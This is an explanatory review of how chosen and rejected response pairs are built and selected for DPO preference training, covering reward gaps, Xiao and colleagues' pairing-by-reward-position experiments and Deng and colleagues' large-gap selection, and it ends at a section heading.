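# Reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses: what the empirical studies found

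## How preference pairs are built and what a reward gap measures

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chat model. It starts from a language model that already writes fluent text and mostly follows instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair as the chosen response and the worse one as the rejected response, and adjust the model so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Human annotators used to do the marking, but in many recent experiments another model does it, usually by giving each answer a numerical score. Unlike a plain verdict, these scores also provide a reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. Researchers can make the gap wide or narrow by picking different answers, but published advice on how wide to make it conflicts, as Won,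 Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Differential Information*.

### From a prompt to a trained model

In the older way to train on preferences, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Developers still use reward models, but earlier in the process, to score the answers that go into the pairs.

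Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual pipeline. The policy, meaning the model in training, randomly samples several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. For each prompt, the researcher takes the highest-scored response as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected, discards the rest, and trains the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. This best-versus-worst pairing produces the widest reward gap that the sampled responses allow.

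Much of the later work copies the settings that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used in *SimPO*. They sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 (which controls how random the sampling is), scored them with the model PairRM, and paired the best with the worst. They also tried a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, on the same kind of data and got clearly better results, so the scorer matters as well as the pairing rule.

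On-policy responses are written by the policy being trained. Meng and colleagues describe their setup only as "closer to" on-policy, because they sampled all the responses in a single pass before training, and the policy changes during training. Off-policy responses come from other models or from people. The standard example is the dataset introduced in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Many researchers keep only the prompts and sample new responses from their own policy, so a study that names UltraFeedback as its data may not have used the original answers. Meng and colleagues trained their weaker starting models on the original answers and their stronger ones on regenerated pairs.

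Most of the results come from two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model and GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the trained model would win if both models' answers were equally long. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), consists of 500 difficult prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, from 26.0 to 40.3 percent. A difference of two or three points between pairing rules is small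 by comparison, and it depends on a model's judgments.

### The DPO loss and the two gaps

DPO borrows its link between scores and preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two responses to prompt x have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 3 gives 95 percent and a gap of 6 gives 99.8 percent. Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, but doubling both rewards does, so a gap of 3 from one reward model need not mean the same as a gap of 3 from another.

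Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences: earn high reward without straying far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before training. A constant β sets the penalty for straying. The exact solution to this problem takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

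r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the rescaling term. Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another response to the same prompt. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for a single pair:

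loss = −log σ(βm),

m = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

In these papers, "gap" may refer to either of two quantities. The explicit reward gap is r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), where r comes from an external reward model or judge. The implicit reward gap is βm, which is computed only from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. The implicit gap changes at every training step, whereas the explicit gap is fixed once the responses have been scored.

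The implicit gap m also always starts at zero. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. Every pair therefore starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whether the reward model scored its two responses six points apart or a tenth of a point apart. The explicit gap determines which response is chosen and which is rejected, but it does not appear in the loss. A wide explicit gap can help or hurt training only through how good the responses are, how visibly they differ, and how often the label is right.

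Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the implicit gap equals the explicit one for a perfectly aligned policy, which follows from the reward equation above. In practice, DPO does not train the policy toward this equality. If human judges labelled a pair with a true gap of 1 many times, they would reverse the label in about 27 percent of cases, and the average loss over both kinds of label would be lowest at βm = 1, the true gap. But a reward model that always marks the higher-scored response as chosen never supplies the reversed labels. The loss then keeps falling however large m becomes, and training pushes a near-tie apart by the same formula as a clear win.

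The implicit gap measures only a change relative to the reference model, so it can be positive even when the policy gives the rejected response a higher likelihood. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-likelihood per token under the policy in only about half of the training pairs.

### How strongly each pair pulls

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, takes two steps to derive. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), because σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) and 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u). Now set u = βm. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing, so the chain rule gives

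∇loss = −β σ(−βm) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Training moves against this gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 for every pair at the start, rises towards 1 if the policy moves in the wrong direction on that pair, and falls towards 0 as m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word.

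How quickly a pair's weight falls as m grows depends on β. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' work, a pair with m = 20 has a weight of σ(−2), about 0.12, which is roughly a quarter of its initial value. At β = 0.01, the lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, the same pair has a weight of σ(−0.2), about 0.45, which is still close to its initial value.

An m of 20 is not extreme, either. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), and responses in UltraFeedback average about 305 tokens. If the policy makes each token of the chosen response about 3 percent more likely and each token of the rejected response about 3 percent less likely, m is roughly 20.

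The gradient also has a factor of β in front of the weight. Including it, the full coefficient at m = 20 is about 0.012 for β = 0.1 and 0.0045 for β = 0.01, so the smaller β does not produce the larger raw gradient. But this factor is the same for all pairs in a run, and the optimisers in common use (RMSprop for Rafailov and colleagues, Adam for Meng and colleagues) largely rescale it away, whereas the weight varies from pair to pair. A pair that the policy separates easily will soon contribute little to training at β = 0.1 but will keep contributing at β = 0.01, so two studies with different values of β could plausibly reach different conclusions about the same pairs. A wide explicit gap probably makes a pair easy to separate, since the two texts should differ more obviously, but the formula does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested empirically.

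### Five responses and three possible pairs

Suppose the policy writes five responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The mean is 4. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and the table shows three of them. The last column assumes the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, though scores from real reward models may not be.

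| Pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Explicit gap | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that a judge agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 99.8% |
| Moderate | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Near-tie, by explicit gap | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |

A large reward gap might help by reducing the number of mislabeled pairs, since a reward model that is off by a point or two will still rank a response that deserves a 7 above one that deserves a 1. Pairs with a small gap might teach the policy more, because it probably does not yet distinguish a response that scores 5 from one that scores 4.

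A larger reward gap makes a label more likely to be correct on average, but this can fail badly for a single pair. Huang and colleagues show a pair from Meng and colleagues' data in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large would make the label almost certain. The language model's own implicit gap for the pair was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer.

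Changing the gap means changing the reward of the chosen response, the rejected response, or both. A pair with rewards of 7 and 4 has the same gap as a pair with rewards of 4 and 1, but the first trains the policy towards the best of the five responses and the second towards an average one. An experiment that widens the gap with better chosen responses therefore tests something different from one that uses worse rejected responses.

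Some pairing rules select responses by their position in the reward distribution instead of by rank, for instance the response closest to two standard deviations below the mean. In the example, that point is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and no response scores that low. Among five scores, one can be a full two standard deviations below the mean only if the other four are equal. Such a rule needs many more samples per prompt before it selects anything other than the worst response.

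### Constructing pairs and selecting them

Everything so far concerns pair construction, which means choosing two of the responses to a prompt to form a pair. Other studies examine pair selection, which means choosing which pairs from an existing dataset to train on. A "large gap" means something different in pair selection.

Suppose the example also includes a second prompt, an easy factual question on which the five responses score 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. Best-versus-worst pairing gives a gap of 6 on the first prompt and 0.6 on the second. The construction rule counts both as large-gap pairs because each is the widest available for its prompt. A researcher who then selects the half of the dataset with the largest gaps keeps the first pair and drops the second. Unlike construction rules, which keep every prompt and vary the responses, selection rules discard prompts. This shrinks the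 dataset and shifts its mix of tasks, probably towards those where the policy's answers vary more in quality. Huang and colleagues compare their selected 40 percent of pairs with a random 40 percent, which controls for the size of the dataset but not for the mix of tasks.

The two operations are often done in sequence. Huang and colleagues selected pairs from preference datasets that Meng and colleagues had released, in which the pairs came from several responses to each prompt. If each pair matched the best response with the worst, even the narrowest gap in the data was the widest available for its prompt. A finding that narrow-gap pairs are less useful is then little evidence of what would happen if one deliberately paired a response scored 5 with one scored 4 when the same prompt also had responses scored 7 and 1.

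Under DPO's definition, the implicit reward gap is zero for every pair until the policy differs from its reference model, so it can't be used to rank pairs before training. A researcher has to train for a while first, compare two models that already differ, or use a definition without a reference model. SimPO, a method from Meng and colleagues, uses such a definition. It defines a response's implicit reward as β times its average log-probability per token, so the gap between two responses is generally not zero at the start. Meng and colleagues also subtract a fixed target gap inside the loss, and found that raising the target improved the quality of the model's answers up to a point and then made it worse. The target sets how far apart training should push the two responses in the policy's probabilities, and doesn't affect which pairs are chosen.

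Selecting by explicit gap and selecting by implicit gap can also lead to opposite decisions about the same pair. Huang and colleagues give the example of a pair with large gaps of both kinds. A rule that selects large explicit gaps would keep it, but one that selects small implicit gaps would discard it because the policy already separates the two responses. Huang and colleagues define both gaps as absolute values, so a small implicit gap means that the policy has little preference between the two responses. Their mislabelled pair, with a signed implicit gap of −5.5, therefore counts as having a large gap. If the sign were kept, the gap would count as very small, and a rule that selects small implicit gaps would select the pair for training with the wrong answer as the chosen response.

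## Twenty-one pairings by reward position: Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues started their study of pair construction from a practical puzzle. Pairing the best response with the worst works well with five samples per prompt, but increasing the number to two hundred mostly did not give them a stronger model, even though the best response should be better and the reward gap wider.

Xiao and colleagues trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 were already trained as assistants. The other two, called Llama-Base and Mistral-Base here, were raw text predictors, so they first fine-tuned them on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations. Each model generated its own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM scored them. DPO then ran for one epoch, a single pass through the pairs. The constant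 β was 0.1 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.01 for the other three models.

### Two hundred samples under the usual rule

Xiao and colleagues report in their abstract that performance declines under best-versus-worst pairing as the number of samples grows. The decline was clear in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though it was uneven. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.23 percent after training on the best and worst of five samples, 46.88 percent with 20 samples, 42.98 percent with 60, 43.11 percent with 200 and 42.01 percent with 400.

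The other three models did not show the same decline. Between five samples and 200, Llama-Base went from 16.58 to 16.82 percent and Mistral-Base from 16.03 to 15.86, both negligible changes, while Mistral-Instruct rose from 30.96 to 33.49. The average across all four models rose by about a tenth of a percentage point, a small gain for the computation required by forty times as much sampling.

### Seven positions and 84 trained models

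To find a better use for the larger pool, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 rewards for each prompt. They took the lowest-scored response, the highest-scored response, and the responses with rewards closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. These seven positions allow 21 pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

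If rewards follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of responses score below μ−2σ, or four or five in a pool of 200. The response nearest μ−2σ is therefore roughly the fifth-worst of the 200, so the rejected response at this position is still bad compared with the model's other responses.

The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent for the datasets that used the maximum as the chosen response, with two baselines underneath.

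| Rejected response | Llama-Base | Llama-Instruct | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| μ−2σ | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| μ−σ | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| μ | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| μ+σ | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| μ+2σ | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |
| *Best versus worst of five* | 16.58 | 45.23 | 16.03 | 30.96 |
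| *No preference training* | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |

In every column, the best rejected response is the one at μ−2σ. Replacing the minimum with the μ−2σ response also raised the win rate for every chosen position from the mean upwards in all four models, or sixteen comparisons out of sixteen. A single difference of a point or two could be sampling error, and the sixteen are not fully independent because the datasets share responses, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

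The evidence about the chosen response is weaker. Xiao and colleagues favour pairing μ+2σ with μ−2σ and write that this pair beats the others in most cases. It has the highest figure for the two Llama models, at 19.45 and 48.18 percent, though for Llama-Instruct its lead over the maximum is 0.06 points. Both Mistral models did about a point and a half better with the maximum. The favoured pair beats the best and worst of five by 1.7 to 3.0 points on every model, which is a modest gain for so much extra sampling.

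Pairs with very small explicit reward gaps, less than one standard deviation, did badly at both ends of the reward range. Llama-Instruct scored 25.94 percent when trained to prefer the maximum-reward response over the μ+2σ response, and 25.42 percent when trained to prefer the μ−2σ response over the minimum, compared with 23.75 percent without preference training. In the first case, the training loss barely fell, so the policy evidently learned little about what separates the best of 200 responses from the fifth-best.

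Xiao and colleagues also state that no pairing left a model worse than it was before DPO, although in their own results Mistral-Instruct fell from 17.63 to 17.47 percent after training on μ−2σ against the minimum. That drop is too small to be meaningful, but training on that dataset produced no improvement that the benchmark could detect.

Without the length adjustment, μ−2σ isn't the best rejected position for every model. Llama-Base had its highest raw win rate, 17.16 percent, when the maximum-reward response was paired with a rejected response at μ+σ, three standard deviations higher. Its raw win rate with μ−2σ was only 13.67 percent. For Llama-Instruct and Mistral-Base, μ−2σ is best with or without the adjustment. Mistral-Instruct can't be checked, because the appendix prints the Llama-Instruct grid again in place of the Mistral-Instruct one.

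### Four hundred samples and the plateau

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, training on 11 of the 21 pairings. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 400 samples lies on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest 2.97 below it, so the seven positions are almost exactly one standard deviation apart. The gaps below are calculated on that assumption, and the win rates are again length-controlled.

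| Rejected response | Gap, maximum chosen | Win rate | Gap, μ+2σ chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.9σ | 42.01 | 5.0σ | 39.35 |
| μ−2σ | 5.0σ | 49.09 | 4.0σ | 50.71 |
| μ−σ | 4.0σ | 48.27 | 3.0σ | 48.41 |
| μ | 3.0σ | 48.21 | 2.0σ | 46.79 |
| μ+σ | 2.0σ | 42.32 | 1.0σ | 35.15 |
| μ+2σ | 1.0σ | 28.42 | – | – |

When the chosen response is the one with the maximum reward, moving the rejected response from μ−2σ up to μ lowers the win rate by less than one point. The gap narrows from five standard deviations to three over that range. Outside it, the win rate drops further, to 42.32 when the rejected response is at μ+σ, 28.42 at μ+2σ, and 42.01 at the minimum.

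The drop in performance when the rejected response is the worst in the pool is surprisingly sharp. In a pool of 400, the response nearest μ−2σ is about the ninth-worst. Using that response instead of the worst one gained seven points when the chosen response was the maximum, and eleven when it was at μ+2σ. Moving from the ninth-worst to a response of average reward, a far larger change in rank, lowered performance by between one and four points. The problem therefore seems limited to a handful of the lowest-reward responses.

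The plateau is also flatter for Llama-Instruct than for the other models. In the 200-sample results, moving the rejected response from μ−2σ to μ lowered the score by 0.4 points for Llama-Instruct, 1.3 for Llama-Base, 2.3 for Mistral-Base and 5.3 for Mistral-Instruct. Mistral-Instruct has no real plateau, and it did best with a gap close to the widest available. Using the minimum-reward response as the rejected one still scored within a point of its best result.

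One possible reason is that β was ten times higher for Mistral-Instruct. Easily separated pairs lose their weight sooner at a higher β, so bad pairs of that kind would harm training less. But only one model was trained at that value, so an effect of β can't be distinguished from an effect of the model.

The 400-sample results also probably contain a row copied by mistake. They list the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16.58 percent, with a raw win rate of 11.29, while the paper's other table of baselines gives the same model 23.75 and 24.23. The lower figures are identical to those for Llama-Base after training on the best and worst of five. With 23.75 as the baseline, the weakest pairing in the 400-sample run added 4.7 points, not 11.8. Comparisons among the trained models are unaffected.

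### How wide the "moderate" gap is

Although the result counts against the widest available gap, it implies that people who build preference pairs from five sampled responses should widen their gaps.

The expected value of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution is

E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of drawing a value below x. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 draws all fall below x, and the factor n appears because any of the draws could be the highest. For n = 5 the integral comes to 1.163. By symmetry the lowest draw averages −1.163, so the expected distance between best and worst is about 2.3 standard deviations. Repeating the calculation for other pool sizes gives the following.

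| Samples per prompt | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1σ |
| 5 | 2.3σ |
| 20 | 3.7σ |
| 60 | 4.6σ |
| 200 | 5.5σ |
| 400 | 5.9σ |

Xiao and colleagues favour a pair with a reward gap of 4σ. This is smaller than the 5.5σ gap from best-versus-worst pairing with 200 samples, but about 1.7 times as wide as the gap from the common practice of using five samples. Best-versus-worst pairing reaches an average gap of 4σ at about 27 samples. Among the pool sizes with published figures for Llama-Instruct, it worked best at 20 samples, where the expected gap is 3.7σ.

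The spread of raw rewards varies across prompts and reward models, so a gap needs a common unit. For two random prompts, Xiao and colleagues plotted the rewards of 400 responses under ArmoRM and found standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.010. Under a second reward model, Skywork, the standard deviations for two prompts were 3.7 and 5.4. A gap of 4σ is therefore about 0.02 to 0.04 points on ArmoRM's scale and 15 to 22 on Skywork's. Even with a single reward model, a fixed target in reward points would not carry over from one prompt to the next.

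All of these widths assume that rewards are normally distributed, and the evidence for that is mixed. Xiao and colleagues fitted normal curves to their plots but also note that reward scores are often skewed or clustered. In *AdaBoN* (2025), Raman, Asi and Kale examined 12 combinations of language model and reward model and found mostly smooth distributions that can be skewed and have a few peaks. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the rewards for single prompts form two clusters under all three reward models in the study. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares 8,192 scores per prompt with a normal distribution and finds that they differ even when the mean and variance are matched.

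The experiments don't depend on normality, because any set of scores has a response closest to μ−2σ. But the meaning of that label depends on the distribution. If a prompt's rewards formed two tight clusters of equal size, every response would lie about one standard deviation from the mean, and the response closest to μ−2σ would be the minimum. In Xiao and colleagues' data, training on the minimum and training on the μ−2σ response produced clearly different models, so the two must have been different responses for many prompts. A long lower tail would make the real gap between best and worst wider than the table suggests.

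The test of rejected responses further below the mean has a related weakness. With 200 samples per prompt and the maximum as the chosen response, Llama-Instruct reached 44.10 percent when the rejected response was the one closest to μ−3σ, 43.61 percent when it was the one closest to μ−4σ, and 43.11 percent when it was the minimum. Xiao and colleagues conclude that positions beyond two standard deviations add nothing. But if rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 averages μ−2.75σ. For about three prompts in four, no response would lie below μ−3σ, so the minimum would be the closest to it. The same would be true of μ−4σ for more than 99 percent of prompts. The three datasets were therefore largely the same, so similar results are unsurprising.

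### The worst of five as a stand-in

Computing μ and σ reliably takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues end with a simpler rule. The chosen response is the best of n samples, and the rejected response is the worst of five random samples, so only the chosen response improves as n grows. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for μ−2σ when the pool is too small to estimate the distribution.

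The worst of five normal draws averages μ−1.16σ, well above μ−2σ, and it falls below μ−2σ for only about 11 percent of prompts. The mistake may come from a textbook approximation in the paper's appendix, which puts the lowest of n draws at μ − σ√(2 log n). For n = 5 that gives μ−1.79σ, which is fairly close to μ−2σ. But the approximation is meant for large n, and at n = 5 it overstates the distance below the mean by about half.

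The plateau makes the error harmless for Llama-Instruct. The worst of five responses lands between μ−2σ and μ for about 86 percent of prompts, and the win rate hardly changes within that range. The worst response lies above the mean only when all five do, which happens once in 32 prompts, and it rarely reaches the extreme low tail where the damage occurs. For the Mistral models, the proxy probably lowers the win rate, since moving the rejected response from μ−2σ to μ−σ reduced it by more than two points in each model.

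The gap under this rule also grows with n. At n = 5 the rule is identical to ordinary best-versus-worst pairing, with a gap of 2.3σ. At n = 200 the gap is 2.75σ + 1.16σ, or about 3.9σ, almost as large as the favoured pair's gap.

As Xiao and colleagues hoped, win rates under the rule rose with n in all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. The pattern held for that model when they replaced ArmoRM with Skywork. Outside AlpacaEval, the additional samples made little difference. The trained Llama-Instruct scored 61.43 percent on ARC, a set of science questions, with either five or 200 samples per prompt. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, its score rose from 76.88 to 77.26 percent. These scores are all above the untrained model's, so the rule did no harm there.

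Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with Meng and colleagues' published figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five samples. With 400 samples, their DPO model reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1 percent, and 37.3 percent on Arena-Hard, against 48.2 and 35.2 for the earlier DPO model. The earlier SimPO model still scored clearly higher on the length-controlled measure, at 53.7.

Two details weaken the comparison. The new method's figures match those for pairing the maximum with μ−2σ to the last printed digit, so they seem to come from that pairing and not from the worst-of-five rule. Also, Xiao and colleagues got 45.23 percent when they ran five-sample DPO themselves, while Meng and colleagues got 48.2 percent with nearly the same recipe. That difference is as large as the gain that Xiao and colleagues report from better pairing.

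### The overfitting explanation

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the minimum works so poorly as the rejected response because it leads to overfitting, and they offer a short mathematical argument. The expected gap between the best and worst of n responses is roughly 2σ√(2 log n). They put this gap into the DPO loss, as log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ now denotes the logistic function. As n grows, the gap grows, so the logistic function approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0. They argue that the learning signal then fades and the policy fits statistical oddities instead of general patterns.

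The letter r stands for the implicit reward in the DPO loss but for ArmoRM's score in the formula for n samples. Because the DPO loss does not contain ArmoRM's score, a wide gap in ArmoRM scores cannot saturate it.

The argument also fails if one accepts the substitution. With ArmoRM's standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.010, the best and worst of 400 responses differ by at most about 0.06 points. The logistic function of 0.06 is 0.515, barely above its value of 0.5 at a gap of zero, so it does not saturate. With Skywork, the best and worst of five responses differ by more than eight points, where the logistic function exceeds 0.999. If the argument were right, ArmoRM pairs would be safe at any pool size and Skywork pairs would be useless even with a pool of five. Neither prediction fits the experiments.

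A version of the idea that uses the implicit gap is more plausible. The best and worst of 400 responses may differ so visibly that the policy separates them early, after which the pair contributes little to training. The training curves are consistent with the first part of this explanation, because the maximum-against-minimum dataset had the lowest loss of the six that Xiao and colleagues plotted for each instruct model.

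Training lasted one epoch, so the loss at each step came from pairs the policy had not yet trained on. The falling loss therefore means the policy had learned some feature that separates best from worst on new prompts too, whereas low loss on examples it had already seen would usually suggest overfitting. Learning that feature did less to improve the kind of answers that AlpacaEval tests.

The grid of results gives more direct evidence against the idea that excessive width is to blame. With the minimum as the rejected response, narrowing the gap by using a lower-scored chosen response reduced the win rate. For Llama-Instruct with 200 samples, the win rate rose steadily as the chosen response moved from μ−2σ to the maximum: 25.42, 32.22, 37.72, 39.20, 42.63 and 43.11 percent. The maximum was also the best partner for the minimum in the other three models.

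Along this row, the chosen response also gets better as the gap widens, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) stresses the need for high-reward responses in the data. The rise therefore doesn't prove that a wider gap helps, but it does make it hard to argue that wide gaps are the problem.

The 400-sample run also contains two pairings with the same expected gap of 5σ. Choosing the maximum and rejecting μ−2σ gave 49.09 percent, while choosing μ+2σ and rejecting the minimum gave 39.35 percent. The chosen response is unlikely to explain this difference of nearly ten points, because μ+2σ did slightly better than the maximum when each was paired with μ−2σ. Skewed rewards could make the two gaps somewhat unequal, but using the minimum as the rejected response is probably harmful for some reason other than the size of the gap.

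### Broken responses as a rival cause

The most obvious possible explanation is that some of the responses are broken. A language model sampled hundreds of times will occasionally repeat itself endlessly, answer in the wrong language or stop after three words. A reward model would probably give these responses the lowest scores. Training would then teach the policy to prefer its best answer to broken text that it almost never writes anyway.

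Suppose that one response in a hundred is broken and that broken responses always score lowest. The worst of five responses would then be broken for 5 percent of prompts, the worst of 20 for 18 percent, the worst of 60 for 45 percent and the worst of 400 for 98 percent. A pool of 400 would contain about four broken responses, so the ninth-worst, near μ−2σ, would usually be an ordinary bad answer. This rate is hypothetical, but a rate of that order would explain the drop between 20 and 60 samples, the abrupt fall below μ−2σ, and a training loss that gets very low without much benefit.

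Scoring errors could produce a similar pattern. The lowest of 400 scores is more likely than most to be one that the reward model got badly wrong, and the response that received it may be decent. *BEACON* (2025), which concerns when to stop sampling, describes prompts with noisy, uninformative low scores under a different reward model.

Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on data like these. Xiao and colleagues do not report what their minimum-reward responses looked like. The closest experiment is in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), where Cai, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. GPT-4o supplied a correct program as the chosen response for each prompt, and only the source of the rejected response varied.

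When Cai and colleagues used gibberish of matching length as the rejected response, DPO helped only slightly more than continued training on the correct programs alone, except at 7 billion parameters, where the gain was larger. Faulty programs from a smaller model worked better than gibberish at every size, even when paired with the wrong prompts.

Low probability alone did not make a rejected response less useful for training. From eight candidate programs per prompt, Cai and colleagues selected rejected responses to which the reference model assigned either lower or higher probability, while keeping the share of passed tests equal and the lengths close. Training on the less likely responses produced the better model for every source. In the clearest case, the average success rate was 63.14 percent, compared with 61.88 percent for the more likely ones.

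These results fit the suspicion about broken text. A rejected response can be unusual and still useful, provided that it is a genuine attempt at the task. The results also fit the finding that training against the minimum still raised Llama-Instruct far above its untrained score, which would be expected if the rejected responses were nearly useless but the chosen ones still helped. But code with a teacher's chosen responses is very different from a chat model's own samples scored by ArmoRM, and gibberish made for an experiment may differ from the failures that a model produces by itself.

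To test directly whether malformed responses caused the low win rate, one could keep the same sampling method, remove those responses from each pool of 400, form best-versus-worst pairs from the remainder, and train Llama-3-8B-Instruct again. If the win rate rose from 42 percent to about 49 with the gap still above 5σ, the malformed responses would be the cause. If it stayed at 42 percent, the cause would have to be the width of the gap or errors by the reward model.

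## Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps: Deng and colleagues

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, selected which existing pairs to train on, whereas Xiao and colleagues kept every prompt and changed which two of its responses formed the pair. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping the pairs with the largest reward gaps, often a tenth of the dataset or less, and discarding the rest. They released the paper in February 2025 and later revised it, with a new name for the method and some new results.

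### How label noise shrinks the learned reward

Deng and colleagues begin with a theoretical argument about a simplified reward. A model turns each prompt and response into a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. Training has to recover the weights from labelled pairs. If d is the true reward gap between two responses, an accurate judge prefers the better one with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. The argument assumes an inaccurate judge that acts as if the gap were d + ζ, where ζ is a random error that could come from a human annotator or a flawed reward model.

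Training fits the average of the judge's preferences. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when

σ(learned gap) = average of σ(d + ζ).

The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so an error that adds two points to the gap changes the probability less than one that subtracts two points. Suppose the true gap is 2 and ζ is either +2 or −2, with equal probability. The judge then prefers the better response with probability σ(4) = 0.982 or σ(0) = 0.5. The average is 0.741, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. Training recovers about half of the true gap, even though the errors average zero. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. If the errors are so large that every label is a coin toss, the best-fitting weights are zero.

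The same error reduces a wide gap by a smaller percentage. With a true gap of 6 and the same ζ, the learned gap is 4.7, a loss of 22 percent instead of 47.

If the developer in the first example keeps only the pairs to which the judge assigns a wide gap, those are the pairs with an error of +2, and the learned gap becomes 4, twice the true one. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and give two reasons for it. Errors rarely reverse the preference when the judge's gap is wide, and the errors among the selected pairs tend to be positive. They propose using the inflation to offset the shrinkage. They give the direction of each effect but no cut-off at which the two cancel. They also warn that if the weights can separate all the selected pairs perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

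Shrinkage alone is a weak reason to discard data. In DPO's solution the reward appears only as r/β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. If all rewards shrank by the same factor, a developer could undo the shrinkage by lowering β. Selecting pairs can achieve something that adjusting β can't, but only if it removes pairs that push the policy in the wrong direction.

The argument also assumes that the reward model's errors have no systematic bias. A reward model that always favours long answers would shift the weights towards length, and keeping only the pairs with its largest gaps would probably shift them further. The argument assumes a single noisy judge too, whereas in the experiments one judge supplied the labels and another supplied the explicit gaps, so a wide explicit gap mostly means that the two judges agree.

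### Turning two gaps into one score

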